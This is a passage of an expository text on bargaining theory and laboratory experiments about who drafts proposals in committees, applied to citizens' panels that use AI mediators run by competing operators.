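With three patient members and majority rule, working backwards again gives the shares. If the first two drafts fail, the third drafter must offer another member 1/3, because after her the draw is open to everyone again. The first drafter can't draft next and has only an even chance of being the third drafter's partner, so the second drafter can win his vote with 1/6 and keep 5/6. In the first round, each of the two who have not drafted has an even chance of being second and keeping that 5/6, so the first drafter must offer one of them 5/12 and keeps 7/12.

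The table gives the first drafter's share under simple majority in groups whose members are patient. In the last column, the talks end and everyone gets nothing if every member has drafted a proposal and none has passed.

| Members | Fresh draw each round | No repeats, then a new cycle | No repeats, one cycle only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

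The rule lowers the drafter's share because, if her draft fails, she also loses the next turn, which improves everybody else's chance of getting it. In *One Bite at the Apple*, Kim (2017) studied an earlier version in which nobody drafts twice and found that the first drafter's share does not depend on the size of the group.

Under unanimity, patient members get equal shares if a new cycle follows. If the talks end after one cycle, the first drafter keeps only 1 − δ. In a group of three with δ = 0.9, she gets 0.10 and the others get 0.45 each. Drafting first is a disadvantage here because she will not draft again and still needs both of the other members' votes.

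The no-repeat rule makes drafters partly predictable, but in the first round it rules out only the current drafter. It rules out more people as drafts fail. In a patient group of five, the first drafter keeps a share of 0.53, but the second would keep 0.64 and the third 0.87, because earlier drafters accept so little in return for their votes. In the model the first draft always passes, so these later shares never arise. A panel that often rejects drafts would lose much of the benefit and might do better to put everyone back in the draw after each failure.

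### Chances by faction or by size

So far everyone in the draw has had the same chance of drafting. In *Proposal Rights and Political Power*, Kalandrakis (2004) let those chances vary and proved that for any division of expected shares, there is a set of chances that produces it in at least one equilibrium. This holds whatever the members' patience and the voting rule, provided that extra supporters never make a draft fail.

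In one of his examples, four members must divide a sum, and a draft needs the consent of a member with a veto and of two of the other three. All four can still expect a quarter each if the veto holder drafts 20% of the time and the others between 24% and 30% each. In a case with three members, even one who could pass any draft alone and is more patient than the other two expects only a ninth of the sum if she drafts about 3% of the time. Voting rules can't produce every division when the drafting chances are fixed. If two members are equally likely to draft, for example, no voting rule will give one of them everything. Votes still matter in that case, but designers of a constitution who weigh votes carefully and neglect drafting may miss the balance they want.

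The right chances are not obvious, though. Suppose nine members form factions of four, three and two. Each faction votes as a bloc, so any two factions have a majority. With δ = 0.9, the standard model gives these expected shares, from the largest faction to the smallest.

| Chances of drafting | Expected shares |
|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| 44%, 33%, 22% | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
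| 56%, 40%, 4% | 0.44, 0.33, 0.22 |

Giving each faction a chance of drafting in proportion to its size makes no difference to expected shares before the draw. The largest faction drafts more often, but the others leave it out of their coalitions more often because it would otherwise demand more for its vote. To give every member the same expected share, the group would have to use the lopsided chances in the last row. In less patient groups, chances proportional to size do favor larger factions. At δ = 0.5, they give the largest faction an expected share of 0.38 and the smallest 0.31. In the laboratory, Lee found that a higher chance of drafting helped people in every treatment but one, so the offsetting effect may be weaker in practice than in theory.

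Equal chances per faction also reward factions for splitting. If the faction of four registers as four separate factions but keeps voting together, it holds four of the six tickets, and at δ = 0.9 its expected share rises from 0.33 to 0.52. Making chances proportional to size removes this incentive, because the four members hold four ninths of the chances however they group themselves.

Operators of AI mediators have no such natural size, and a second mediator costs little to set up. If the operator at 0.8 enters two more mediators under other names, its chance of drafting rises from one in three to three in five. When the panel votes only once on each draft, this moves the average result from 0.50 to 0.62. A lottery among operators therefore needs a rule about common ownership before any draw takes place.

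### Competing for the turn

Groups often let whoever works or lobbies hardest for the job write the draft. In Huseyin Yildirim's 2007 model, members spend effort before each round, and in the simplest version a member's chance of drafting equals their share of the total effort. Ali (2015), in *Recognition for sale*, studied a harsher contest, in which the highest bidder drafts and everyone, including the losers, pays their bid. The table compares both with a free draw for nine identical members who have δ = 0.9 and value a unit of effort or money as much as a unit of the sum.

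| How the group picks the drafter | Drafter's share, five votes needed | Total spent competing | Drafter's share, nine votes needed | Total spent competing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal draw | 0.60 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Chance in proportion to effort | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Highest bidder, everyone pays | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Competition to draft makes drafting more valuable because the drafter can win votes with smaller shares. A member who rejects a draft must bid or exert effort again, so she expects little from the next round and accepts a small share now. In the auction she expects nothing from the next round, so even under unanimity she accepts a draft that gives her nothing. The winner of the auction keeps the whole sum, but on average the bids add up to the same amount. In the effort contest, a higher quota reduces effort because it narrows the gap between what a member receives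 as drafter and what she receives otherwise.

If a bid costs one member half of what it costs the others, Ali's formulas give that member an expected gain of 0.5 and everyone else zero when no one has a veto. Under unanimity, with δ = 0.9, her expected gain rises to 0.91, because even when somebody else drafts, that person needs her vote and she loses little by waiting. Ali takes these results as a reason for social rules against selling power, and suggests that the model also describes a chair who responds to bribes or lobbying.

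When policy options lie on a line, competition to draft can exclude a centrist drafter. *Dynamic Legislative Bargaining with Endogenous Proposers* (Fong and Deng, 2011) models three parties bidding for the right to propose a policy, which then stays in force as the starting point for the next round. The median party never actively competes, so such a contest lacks the pull towards the centre that a random draw can provide.

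The designer of a contest for the right to draft can also favor some members. In *Orchestrating Organizational Politics* (Fu, Wu and Zhu 2024), the designer multiplies each member's effort by a chosen weight, may add a headstart that requires no effort, and sets the quota of votes needed. Equal chances of drafting can still produce unequal results and a great deal of waste. In one example, three members differ in patience and in how burdensome they find effort, two votes are needed, and the weights give each member exactly a one-third chance of drafting. Net of effort, the three expect 0.15, 0.19 and 0.10 of the sum being divided, and their efforts together use up 0.55 of it.

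Their main result is that a designer who can set everything will always let the drafter decide alone, even if she wants everyone to have an equal chance of drafting. Deciding alone makes drafting a larger prize, so members work harder for it, and she can then use the weights to even out their chances. This recommendation is sensible only under the model's assumptions that the designer values effort, as a party values its activists' work, and does not care how the winner divides the sum. Some of the effort operators spent testing their mediators and improving their drafts would benefit the panel, but effort spent courting the chair would not, and the panel would still face a drafter who does not need its votes.

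### Control of the pool and the draw

Entering an equal draw takes no effort, but somebody has to decide who is in it. In *Endogenous agendas and seniority advantage*, Eguia and Shepsle (2012) model a legislature that votes on its own recognition rule before it divides any money. One member proposes how likely each member is to draft in the first round, and if a majority rejects the proposal, everyone gets an equal chance.

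In a legislature of nine, the member who writes the rules of the lottery gives herself a 5/9 chance of drafting, gives four colleagues 1/9 each and leaves the other four out. Her proposal passes because the four colleagues have the same chance as they would after a rejection. She then expects a third of the money, three times an equal share, while those she left out expect half an equal share. The chances she proposes match the shares that a drawn drafter would propose when dividing money. Choosing the drafter by lot has therefore moved the setter's power to the person who writes the lottery's rules. Eguia and Shepsle have her pick the most senior members as partners in their main equilibrium, but note that other majorities would also work.

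If the draw uses names in a glass bowl or a random number that nobody could know in advance, anyone can check that the result followed the announced list and weights. The chair can then no longer pick a favourite from the list. But someone could still manipulate the list, the weights or the timing of the draw. If the panel draws the whole order of drafters on the first morning, everyone knows the later turns in advance, just as they would with a published rota, even though the draw was honest.

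Leaving one operator out of the pool can matter more than rigging the draw. With operators at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, patient members can keep the outer two's proposals close to 0.5 by being willing to wait for the central operator's draft. If the city government, which accredits the operators, excludes the one at 0.5, the other two have equal chances and the average draft is still 0.5. But the median member no longer has a central draft to wait for, so however patient she is, whichever operator is drawn can pass its own favourite, and the text ends up at 0.2 or 0.8.

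## Theory of taking turns to revise one text

In the procedures described so far, a draft that passes is final. Many groups instead keep a *standing text*, the draft that holds unless a later vote replaces it. One drafter after another proposes a revision, the group votes on each one immediately, and only the text that stands after the last vote takes effect. Voters therefore have to consider what final text each version would lead to, because the next revision may replace a version they like.

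### One drafter makes every revision

In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali and colleagues study a drafter who proposes every revision, with the number of rounds known to everyone. Their example has four possible texts, which the drafter ranks W, X, Y, Z from best to worst. The standing text at the start is Z. Three voters rank the texts as follows.

| Voter | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
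|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Z | W | X | Y |
| 2 | X | Y | Z | W |
| 3 | Y | Z | W | X |

In majority votes, Y beats the original text Z, X beats Y, and W beats X. Over three rounds the drafter proposes Y, then X, then W, and all three pass. She gets her favourite, W, although every voter prefers Z to it.

These voters look ahead, and working backwards shows why they agree. In the last round, the drafter will propose her favourite among the texts that beat the standing one, so Z would become Y, Y would become X, and X would become W. If Z still stands in the second round, approving Y leads to X and rejecting it leads to Y. A majority prefers X, so Y would pass. In the first round, approving Y leads to W and rejecting it leads to X. Voters 1 and 3 prefer W to X, so they vote for Y. Z cannot survive, because even if it lasted until the last round, the drafter would replace it then.

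Ali and colleagues call a problem manipulable if, for every text except the drafter's favourite, there is another that both she and a majority prefer. They prove that, given enough rounds, she gets her favourite from any starting text if and only if the problem is manipulable. The same holds if the talks end once a draft passes, provided she can try again after a rejection. If she had to announce all her proposals before the first vote, the best she could get in the example would be X.

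With one issue, the drafter's power is limited, because many rounds get her no further than a single round would, as in the earlier game with a fixed drafter. With two issues, she is also limited if her favourite lies outside the area the voters' favourites enclose. With three or more issues, the problem is almost always manipulable, even if the voters nearly agree with one another and she is far from all of them. She can therefore gain by adding an issue to the text, even one the group has already settled to her liking.

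When the group divides a sum, the drafter can take all of it in a few rounds. With nine voters and an outside drafter, three rounds are enough if a draft needs five or six votes, five if it needs seven, and nine if it needs eight. Under unanimity she can't do this, because any voter can block a draft that cuts their share.

### What the deadline does

In *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration*, Diermeier and Fong (2010) also give one person every turn, but find that the chance to reopen a text weakens the drafter. In their example, three members divide ten indivisible units, the first member always drafts, and two votes pass a draft. The standing division is 3, 3 and 4, and indifferent members vote yes.

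If the group votes only once, the drafter proposes a division of 7, 3 and 0, and the second member accepts because she still gets 3. If the drafter may reopen the division at any time, she refuses, because a third member with no share would lose nothing by voting for 10, 0 and 0, and the drafter could use his vote to take her share too. She therefore protects his share to keep her own, and the drafter can get no more than 4, with 3 for each of the others.

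A deadline removes this protection. In the last round, the second member can safely accept 7, 3 and 0 because nobody can reopen it. The third member foresees that he will get nothing, so in the previous round he has no reason to vote against a text that leads to 10, 0 and 0. The table adds this case to Diermeier and Fong's two.

| Chances to revise | Drafter | Second member | Third member |
|---|---|---|---|
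| One | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Two, then a deadline | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Unlimited | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The two models differ in other ways. In Diermeier and Fong's model, members benefit from each division while it is in force, whereas in Ali and colleagues' model only the final text counts. Diermeier and Fong also assume that the drafter can return to the issue often enough for members to care a great deal about later rounds, and they call the indivisible units critical to their main results. But the deadline seems to matter most. *Bargaining over an endogenous agenda* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2014) analyses committees that keep amending a text until nobody is able or willing to change it. Only the final text counts there too, yet unlimited reconsideration again constrains a single drafter. Ali and colleagues conclude that such a drafter prefers a moderate number of rounds to either a single round or unlimited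 talks, and so has a reason to invent a deadline if there isn't one.

A citizens' panel has a last session, so the less reassuring result applies to it. If one mediator makes every revision of a recommendation with many clauses, the intermediate votes may hardly constrain the mediator's operator. Diermeier and Fong's result is relevant if the same drafter can reopen the recommendation after the panel has adopted it.

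### Several drafters and the median

Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo (2006), in *The Power of the Last Word in Legislative Policy Making*, proved that a group revising a standing text ends up with the Condorcet winner (the option that beats every other in a majority vote), if one exists, when a majority of the members each get a turn to propose or when that option is the favourite of at least one drafter. The result assumes that everyone knows the order of turns and the number of rounds, and it holds for any starting text.

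The proof in Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo's 2004 manuscript of the article has two steps. First, once someone proposes the Condorcet winner, it will be the final text. It wins any vote in the last round, and in earlier rounds a majority votes for it because they prefer it to whatever else could result. Second, suppose the final text were going to be a different one. A majority prefers the Condorcet winner to that text, and a majority of members have a turn, so at least one member who prefers the Condorcet winner has a turn and would propose it.

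The argument also works for outside drafters who have no vote, as long as at least one of them prefers the median to each other possible result. Two operators on opposite sides of the median are enough. Suppose the panel leaves out the operator at 0.5, the text starts at 0.1, the operator at 0.2 revises first and the one at 0.8 revises last. If the first operator leaves the text unchanged, the last will move it to 0.8. But if the first moves it to 0.5, a majority will reject any further change, so the first operator proposes 0.5 and the panel agrees. When the first draft to pass was final, the same two operators produced either 0.2 or 0.8.

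Having more drafters doesn't help if they all lean the same way. If the operators are at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and each has one turn, the text ends at 0.7 whatever order they go in, as it did in the lottery with very patient members.

### The last word when members compete for benefits

Taking turns to revise has a very different effect when the members compete for benefits. *Democratic Policy Making with Real-Time Agenda Setting* (Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo, 2002) illustrates this with five members who each want one project. A project benefits only the member who wants it, but everybody pays for it. To add numbers to the example, suppose each project is worth 60 to its member, and the projects of members 1 to 5 cost every member 6, 9, 11, 12 and 13 respectively. A revision needs three votes, no project has yet been approved, and member 5 has the last turn.

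If she has the only turn, she needs two other votes. She proposes her own project and the two cheapest others, and members 1 and 2 vote for the package.

Now suppose member 4 revises the text first. The text that comes out of the last turn cannot include his project, so the best he can do is keep his cost down. If he changes nothing, member 5 will pass projects 1, 2 and 5, which would cost him 28. If he proposes project 5 alone, she will leave it as it is, and he pays only 13. Member 3 is in the same position. Members 3, 4 and 5 therefore pass a text that contains only member 5's project.

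| What happens | Members 1 and 2 | Members 3 and 4 | Member 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No projects | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only member 5 revises: projects 1, 2 and 5 | 32 each | −28 each | 32 |
| Member 4 revises, then member 5: project 5 | −13 each | −13 each | 47 |

Four of the five members would have been better off if the group had never met. If member 4 had proposed a package of projects 1, 2 and 5, members 1 and 2 would have voted against it even though it included their own projects. They would have known that if it passed, member 5 would use her last turn to cut both projects, with the votes of members 3 and 4.

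Bernheim and colleagues prove that, in groups of five or more, the last drafter gets this result from any starting text if more than a bare majority of members have a turn, or if the last drafter also has an earlier turn. The final text always includes the last drafter's project and leaves out the projects of enough other members to form a majority with the last drafter. In earlier rounds these members vote to keep costs down, and the cheapest text that can survive the last round contains only the last drafter's project. This text is the Condorcet winner among those that can survive, so it wins for the same reason the median does on a line.

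Giving more people a turn can therefore concentrate power. Here the last drafter has the advantage, whereas the first drafter took everything when turns were announced and there were no revisions.

Fewer turns don't reliably prevent this. Suppose nobody drafts twice in a row and no project costs as much as any two others together. Bernheim and colleagues' formula then implies that, in a group of nine, the last drafter gets this result in at least 39% of the possible orders with two rounds and at least 96% with three. If members learn who drafts next only one round ahead, but know by the third-to-last round when the talks will end, the probability is still at least 89%.

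More outcomes are possible when the group is dividing a sum of money. The last drafter gets at least half. If there are three or more drafters and the last two are different people, her share in equilibrium can be anything from half to the whole. The lower shares depend on indifferent members voting sometimes one way and sometimes the other. If they always vote the same way when indifferent, two rounds are enough to give the last drafter at least 76% in a group of nine and 98% in a group of 101.

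One way to limit the last drafter's power is to collect all revisions before the first vote. Member 5 succeeds because she can respond to what has already passed. If she had to submit project 5 in advance, members 1 to 4 could vote it down each time without fearing that she would turn to members 1 and 2 with a different offer. Another way is to keep members unsure when the talks will end. Bernheim and colleagues note that the last drafter's power can disappear when members don't know who will draft next or whether another round will follow, but they leave open how well this would work in general.

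Drafting last is a less dependable advantage when there is no deadline. Anesi and Seidmann found that a chair who sets the order of drafters can do no better than put herself last if nobody is ever indifferent between two texts and only one stable set of final texts is possible. Otherwise, she may do better if somebody else goes last. A member can even lose by gaining the right to propose, because this changes which coalitions can amend a text, and therefore which texts can last.

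### A new random drafter for each revision

When the possible texts lie on a line, a standing text can reach the median member's favourite even if the group has only two rounds and draws each drafter by lot. *Voting with Random Proposers* (Gersbach and Valkanova 2024, revised August 2026) models a very large group whose members have favourites between 0 and 1. Everybody knows how these favourites are distributed, but not who will be drawn next. A member's loss grows with the square of the distance between the final text and their favourite. There are at least two rounds, and the number is fixed and known. In each round a randomly drawn member proposes a revision, and the group votes between it and the standing text, with ties going to the revision.

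The last drafter behaves like the setter in a single vote, where the standing text remains in place if the proposal fails. An earlier drafter therefore has to consider who might draft next.

Suppose the favourites are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so that the median is 0.5, and the first of two drafters is at 0.8. If she proposes 0.8 and it passes, the last drafter can move the text anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8. There is a 20% chance that he is below 0.2 and moves it to 0.2, and a 20% chance that he is above 0.8 and has to leave it where it is. Otherwise he gets his own favourite, *v*. Her expected squared loss is

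0.2 × 0.6² + ∫ (0.8 − *v*)² d*v* = 0.072 + 0.072 = 0.144,

where the integral runs from 0.2 to 0.8. If she proposes 0.5 instead, nobody can move the text afterwards, and her loss is certain to be 0.3², or 0.09. So she proposes the median, even though the text would average 0.5 either way, because she wants to avoid the risk of a text far on the other side. A drafter at 1 would do the same, since his own favourite would give him an expected loss of 0.33 and the median only 0.25.

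Gersbach and Valkanova prove that in every round except the last, a drafter does best to propose the median unless he and the standing text are both far out on the same side, in which case he proposes his own favourite. Two rounds are therefore enough to reach the median if the starting text or the first drafter is not extreme. They are also enough, whoever drafts first and wherever the text starts, if the mean and median of the members' favourites are close relative to the spread. Otherwise each additional round makes reaching the median more likely, because the text misses it only if every drafter before the last is extreme in the same direction. Even in the least favourable case their theorem covers, the chance of reaching the median is at least 50% with two rounds, 75% with three and nearly 97% with six. The same text wins even if voters don't look ahead and each votes for the text they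 currently prefer.

Gersbach and Valkanova suggest that citizens' assemblies preparing proposals for a city council or parliament have two randomly drawn groups of citizens develop them. The assembly would vote on these proposals and send the winner to the council or parliament. The model supports this most clearly if the second group works on its proposal after the first vote and nobody knows its members beforehand, because the first group's caution comes from not knowing who will follow.

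The procedure also works for operators if they are on both sides of the median. If only the operators at 0.2 and 0.8 are in the draw, the one at 0.8 expects a squared loss of 0.18 from proposing its own favourite and 0.09 from proposing 0.5, so it proposes 0.5. If the operators are at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the next draw can't select one from the other side, so the text stays well above the median.

### When the random draw may not be enough

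The drafter's caution depends on how much she dislikes large distances. If her loss were proportional to distance, the drafter at 0.8 would expect the same loss, 0.3, from either proposal and would have no reason to choose the median. Gersbach and Valkanova note that in this limiting case, the result requires the mean and median to coincide. An operator that cares only about the average position of its texts over many panels would be close to this case.

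Small panels are more likely to be lopsided by chance. Suppose five members are at 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0, the text starts at 0.1, and each member is equally likely to be the drafter in each of two rounds. If the member at 0.9 drafts first, his expected squared loss is 0.154 if he proposes 0.9 and 0.16 if he proposes the median, 0.5. He therefore proposes 0.9, and the final text could be as low as 0.3 or as high as 0.9. Members of a small group may also learn something from a proposal about what others want, which cannot happen in Gersbach and Valkanova's very large group.

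They haven't solved the case in which nobody knows the distribution of favourites, as is usual when a panel first meets. They expect drafters to aim for the median of their beliefs about the group, and to need more rounds as proposals and votes change those beliefs. An opinion poll before the first draft would bring a panel closer to the model.

If members know in advance who will draft last, the result can change even in the evenly spread group. The table shows the text's final position when it starts at 0.1 and the first drafter is at 0.8.

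| Last drafter's favourite | Final text if everyone knows this in advance | Final text if the draw comes late |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

A first drafter who knows that the second is on the other side of the median still proposes the median. If the first drafter knows that they are on the same side, there is no risk of an opponent revising the text, so it ends at the favourite position of whichever drafter is closer to the median. Drawing the second drafter only after the first has proposed therefore keeps the text at the median even when both are on the same side, while announcing the order in advance does so only when they are on opposite sides.

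With several issues, there may be no Condorcet winner for the procedure to find. Gersbach and Valkanova suggest that random drafters could still help a group out of a cycle, but their theorem does not cover this case. Bernheim and colleagues' results on projects give a reason for caution. If every member drafts exactly once, in a random order that nobody learns in advance, the last drafter in a large group still almost always gets a text with only her own project. With two rounds left, everybody can see which two members have not yet drafted, which is enough for members to start voting to keep costs down.

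## Laboratory experiments on proposers and turns

The theory of drafting turns assumes that members anticipate what would follow a rejection and care only about their own share. Researchers have tested it with students who divide real money. In a typical session, a computer sorts the participants into anonymous groups, picks a drafter at random, shows everyone the proposed division and collects the votes. The groups change after every decision so that nobody can build a reputation, and at the end the experimenters pay out one randomly chosen decision.

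### What a drawn drafter keeps

Baranski and Morton (2021) pooled the data from every majority-rule experiment on Baron and Ferejohn's game through 2018 in *The determinants of multilateral bargaining*. The general pattern fits the theory. Drafters ask for more than they offer anyone else, most agreements come without delay, and the most common draft pays only a minimum winning coalition, a group with just enough votes to pass the draft. But drafters share the money more equally with their partners than the theory predicts.

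In *Nominal Bargaining Power, Selection Protocol and Discounting in Legislative Bargaining*, Frechette, Kagel and Morelli (2003) had groups of three divide $30, with the drafter redrawn after each rejection and no cost of delay. In theory, the drafter keeps two thirds. In the drafts that passed, drafters kept 49% on average in sessions with newcomers and 55% in a session with experienced participants. An equal share would be 33%, so drafters got between about half and two thirds of the predicted advantage.

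The votes explain most of this. A member who can expect a third of the money from a new draw should accept a third now, but participants accepted an offer of exactly a third only about half of the time. They were much more willing to accept as the offer approached a half. Given how people voted, a drafter would have earned the most on average by offering one partner between 45% and 50%, and most drafters offered close to that.

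In another version of the experiment, half of the money disappeared with each rejection, which raises the drafter's predicted share to 83%. Participants accepted smaller offers straight away, but drafters took a while to notice. In the last three decisions of the experienced session, drafters asked for 61%, compared with 55% when delay cost nothing, an increase of 6 percentage points where the theory predicts 17. Even with this penalty for delay, few people would accept much less than a third. A tired panel may therefore give its drafter less freedom than the formulas imply, if its members can see what an equal share would be.

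In theory the first draft always passes. In these experiments, 65% to 85% of decisions ended in the first round when delay carried no penalty, and about 90% or more did when it carried a large penalty. The survey *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* (2020) reports that under majority rule, groups of seven had delays more often than groups of three, but under unanimity, group size made no difference. When members could amend a draft before the vote, drafters kept less, but delays became common.

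### When members can talk first

A citizens' panel discusses a topic before anybody drafts a recommendation, but participants in most of these experiments could not talk to each other. In theory, talking changes nothing, because everyone can already work out what the others would accept. In practice, it helps the drafter when a majority decides. The survey describes an experiment by Agranov and Tergiman in which members of five-person groups could send messages to any other member before the drafter made a proposal. Members competed for a place in the coalition by privately telling the drafter how little they would accept, and the drafter chose those who asked for the least. Delays almost disappeared, and drafters kept significantly more than in groups that could not talk. Baranski and Kagel found the same with groups of three.

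Under unanimity, the drafter can't leave anybody out, so members didn't need to bid for a place in the coalition. Most of their messages went to the whole group and dealt with fairness, which led to more equal shares and less delay. But in an experiment by Merkel and Vanberg, where every second of talking raised the risk that the negotiation would end without a proposal, groups that needed unanimity talked for longer and their negotiations broke down more often.

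This is a reason for a panel that decides by majority to keep communication with the drafter public. A drafter who hears from members one at a time can find out who would settle for the least.

### Knowing who drafts next

Under the theory of known turns, the current drafter gets everything if the group announces the next drafter in advance. Agranov, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction in *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* with 267 students at the University of California, Irvine, and the California Institute of Technology. Groups of three decided by majority rule, and delay did not reduce payoffs.

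In the longest games, a group had up to three rounds, and nobody received anything if all three drafts failed. In one version, the group always knew one round ahead who would draft next. In another, it knew two people who might draft next. In the third, it learned nothing about the next drafter until the next round began.

The shorter games present the same problem with some of the reasoning already done. In the one-round game, a failed draft gives one voter 90% of the money and everybody else 5%, so a voter with 5% is obviously the cheaper partner. In the two-round game, these payments follow only if both drafts fail, and the 90% goes to the person who never drafts. That person's vote looks expensive, but the first drafter can buy it for almost nothing. If the first draft failed, the second drafter would buy the first drafter's vote for 5% and leave the person who never drafts with nothing.

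The table shows the first drafter's average share in drafts that passed in the first round. It covers only the second half of each session, when participants knew the game.

| Game | Predicted | Caltech | Irvine |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 95% | 70% | 61% |
| Two rounds, both drafters known | 100% | 60% | 50% |
| Three rounds, next drafter known | 100% | 50% | 43% |
| Three rounds, two candidates known, first drafter among them | 92% | not run | 44% |
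| Three rounds, two candidates known, first drafter not among them | 54% | not run | 43% |
| Three rounds, no advance knowledge | 67% | not run | 41% |

Only the Irvine students played all the versions of the three-round game. The predicted shares for these versions range from 54% to 100%, but the observed shares all lie between 41% and 44% and don't follow the predicted order. Announcing the next drafter did not increase the first drafter's power.

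Advance knowledge may still have affected the third member. Without it, 36% of the Irvine drafts paid only one other person, compared with between 52% and 61% in the versions with some advance knowledge. Each version had only two sessions, so this is only weak evidence that looking at the drafter's share alone could miss some of the harm.

Participants also found it hard to tell which partner was cheaper. At Caltech, the cheaper partner received all the offers made to a single partner in the one-round game, 88% in the two-round game, and 75% in the three-round game with a different drafter next. At Irvine the figures were 99%, 34% and 54%, so most of the single-partner offers in the two-round game there went to the person who would draft next.

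Drafters who did find the cheaper partner still offered more in games with more rounds. In these offers, Caltech drafters asked for 77% of the money in one-round games, 69% in two-round games and just over 50% in three-round games. Irvine drafters asked for 70%, 56% and 52%, respectively.

These equal offers often left somebody out. In the three-round game where a different person drafted next, 45% of all Caltech drafts split the money equally between two people and gave the third little or nothing, while only 15% split it equally among all three. At Irvine, 47% of drafts split it equally between two people and 36% among all three.

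### Complexity as a reason for fairness

Agranov and colleagues argue that people turn to equal shares when a game becomes too complicated for them to tell who is in a strong position. In the one-round game, most drafters tried to take as much as they could, and the inequality of an offer had no detectable effect on votes once the voter's own share was taken into account. This suggests that participants did not simply dislike inequality, since they should then have disliked it in that game too. In the three-round games, voters at both universities were less likely to approve an unequal draft. At Irvine, people in theoretically strong positions were no longer harder to win over than those in weak ones.

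A drafter who cares only about money might still offer half if she is uncertain what her partner will accept. Suppose she offers one partner a share *x*, and the least that partner would accept is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The draft then passes with probability *x* and leaves her with 1 − *x*. If she expects nothing after a rejection, her average gain is *x*(1 − *x*), which is largest when *x* is 1/2. If she expects a share *d* after a rejection, she should keep (1 + *d*)/2, which is 60% when *d* is 20%.

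This kind of uncertainty can't be the whole explanation. In the three-round game where a different player drafted next, first drafters whose drafts failed ended up with about 26% of the money on average. According to the formula, first drafters should have asked for 63%, but those who approached the cheaper partner asked for only 52% or 53%. The researchers suggest that drafters may have ignored the later rounds or been too pessimistic about them. Drafters may also have realised that voters would punish inequality. Given how people actually voted, the most profitable draft in this game kept 53% for the drafter at Caltech and 51% at Irvine.

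The games also differed in their payments, not only in length. The one- and two-round games showed members very unequal payments, while in the three-round games everyone faced the same payment of zero. An equal split may have looked more natural when nothing distinguished the members. At Irvine, equal offers of either kind rose from 14% in the one-round game to 51% in the two-round game, which used the same amounts, so the extra round probably mattered there. At Caltech most of the increase, from 25% to 60%, came with the third round, when the payments changed as well. The evidence that complexity led to equal offers is therefore stronger at Irvine.

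### Unequal chances of drafting

In theory, a better chance of drafting makes a member worse off in some games. Lee tested one such game with 198 participants in Amsterdam. Three members divide €60 over at most two rounds, and their chances of drafting in each round are 36%, 33% and 31%. Whoever drafts in the second round should take everything, so in the first round their votes are worth €21.60, €19.80 and €18.60. The member with the lowest chance has the cheapest vote, so both of the others should choose her as their partner, and nobody should choose the member with the highest chance. Averaged over the draw, the predicted earnings are €14.90, €19.80 and €25.30, so the member with the best chance of drafting should earn over €10 less than the member with the worst.

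This did not happen when participants played both rounds themselves. Even in the last rounds of the session, participants who paid a single partner chose the more expensive one in about 40% of cases. The person with the best chance of drafting received something in 80% of first drafts, and the person with the worst chance in 70%. As a result, a higher chance of drafting never lowered average earnings.

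The member with a 36% chance of being drawn earned less than the member with a 33% chance only when a computer replaced the second round by giving all €60 to one member, drawn according to the same chances. Over the whole session, the two then earned €20.20 and €22.33 on average, respectively. With this simple lottery in place of the uncertain second round, people chose their partners more as the theory predicts. By the last few decisions, however, the difference in earnings was too small to be statistically significant.

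In the second half of each session, participants could spend up to €1 to improve their odds of getting the role they wanted. More than half spent something, and over 70% of those who did wanted the highest chance of drafting, even in the version where it earned them less. Some may have misjudged its value, and others may have liked having power. A group that assigns unequal weights in a lottery should therefore expect members to compete for the larger ones, even if those bring no financial benefit.

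Frechette and colleagues found clearer signs that a member who rarely drafts is chosen as a partner more often. In their groups, two members held 45 votes each and one held 9. Any two members formed a majority, so in theory all three had the same bargaining power. When all three had equal chances of drafting, the large members included the small one only slightly more often than they included each other. When the chances were proportional to votes, the small member drafted 9% of the time. Experienced large members then included the small one in 77% of their drafts and the other large one in 47%. The theory predicts that they would include the small member in about 90%.

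The same experiment helps to explain why parties in real coalition governments tend to receive ministries roughly in proportion to their seats, which seems to leave little room for proposal power. The researchers simulated players who followed Baron and Ferejohn's theory exactly and drafted in proportion to their votes. Using the kind of regression that political scientists run on coalition governments, they found that shares rose with votes, although votes had no effect on bargaining power in the simulation. The shares rose because large parties drafted more often. An average over many decisions can therefore look proportional even though the drafter takes far more than the others each time.

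### Experts and AI advice

Caltech students have much higher average mathematics scores than Irvine students, so comparing the two gives some idea of how experts might behave. The Caltech students took more in the simpler games and moved towards equal shares more slowly. But by the third round they were asking the cheaper partner for almost the same share as the Irvine students were. People who negotiate for a living might hold out longer, but skill alone did not give proposers the predicted power.

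A clever drafter still depends on how others vote. According to Agranov and colleagues, in the three-round game where a different person drafted next, the average draft earned about 90% of what the best possible draft would have. An AI adviser working only for the drafter could therefore have added about a tenth to her earnings.

Advising the voters as well could make a larger difference. If an AI assistant correctly tells a member that the next drafter will leave her out, she has less reason to insist on half, and the present drafter has less reason to offer it. Voters seem to act on the value of waiting when they can see it. The survey describes an experiment by Frechette and Vespa that varied this value widely, and about 90% of votes were consistent with accepting any share at least as large as the value of waiting.

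But Lee found that sophisticated voters alone do not make drafters behave as the theory predicts. In one treatment, a computer cast every vote and accepted any offer that was worth accepting. The drafters knew this, yet even in the last rounds most of those who paid a single partner chose the more expensive one. Behaviour came closer to the theory when the computer took over the whole second round, so that both drafters and voters could see what would follow a rejection. An AI assistant that explained the later rounds to everybody would have a similar effect. If the students shared equally because they were confused, a well-advised panel might lose that protection, and a published rota could then become as dangerous as the theory predicts. A panel that expects its members to use such assistants should not rely on the Irvine results when it decides whether to announce its drafters.

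### Drafters whose drafts fail

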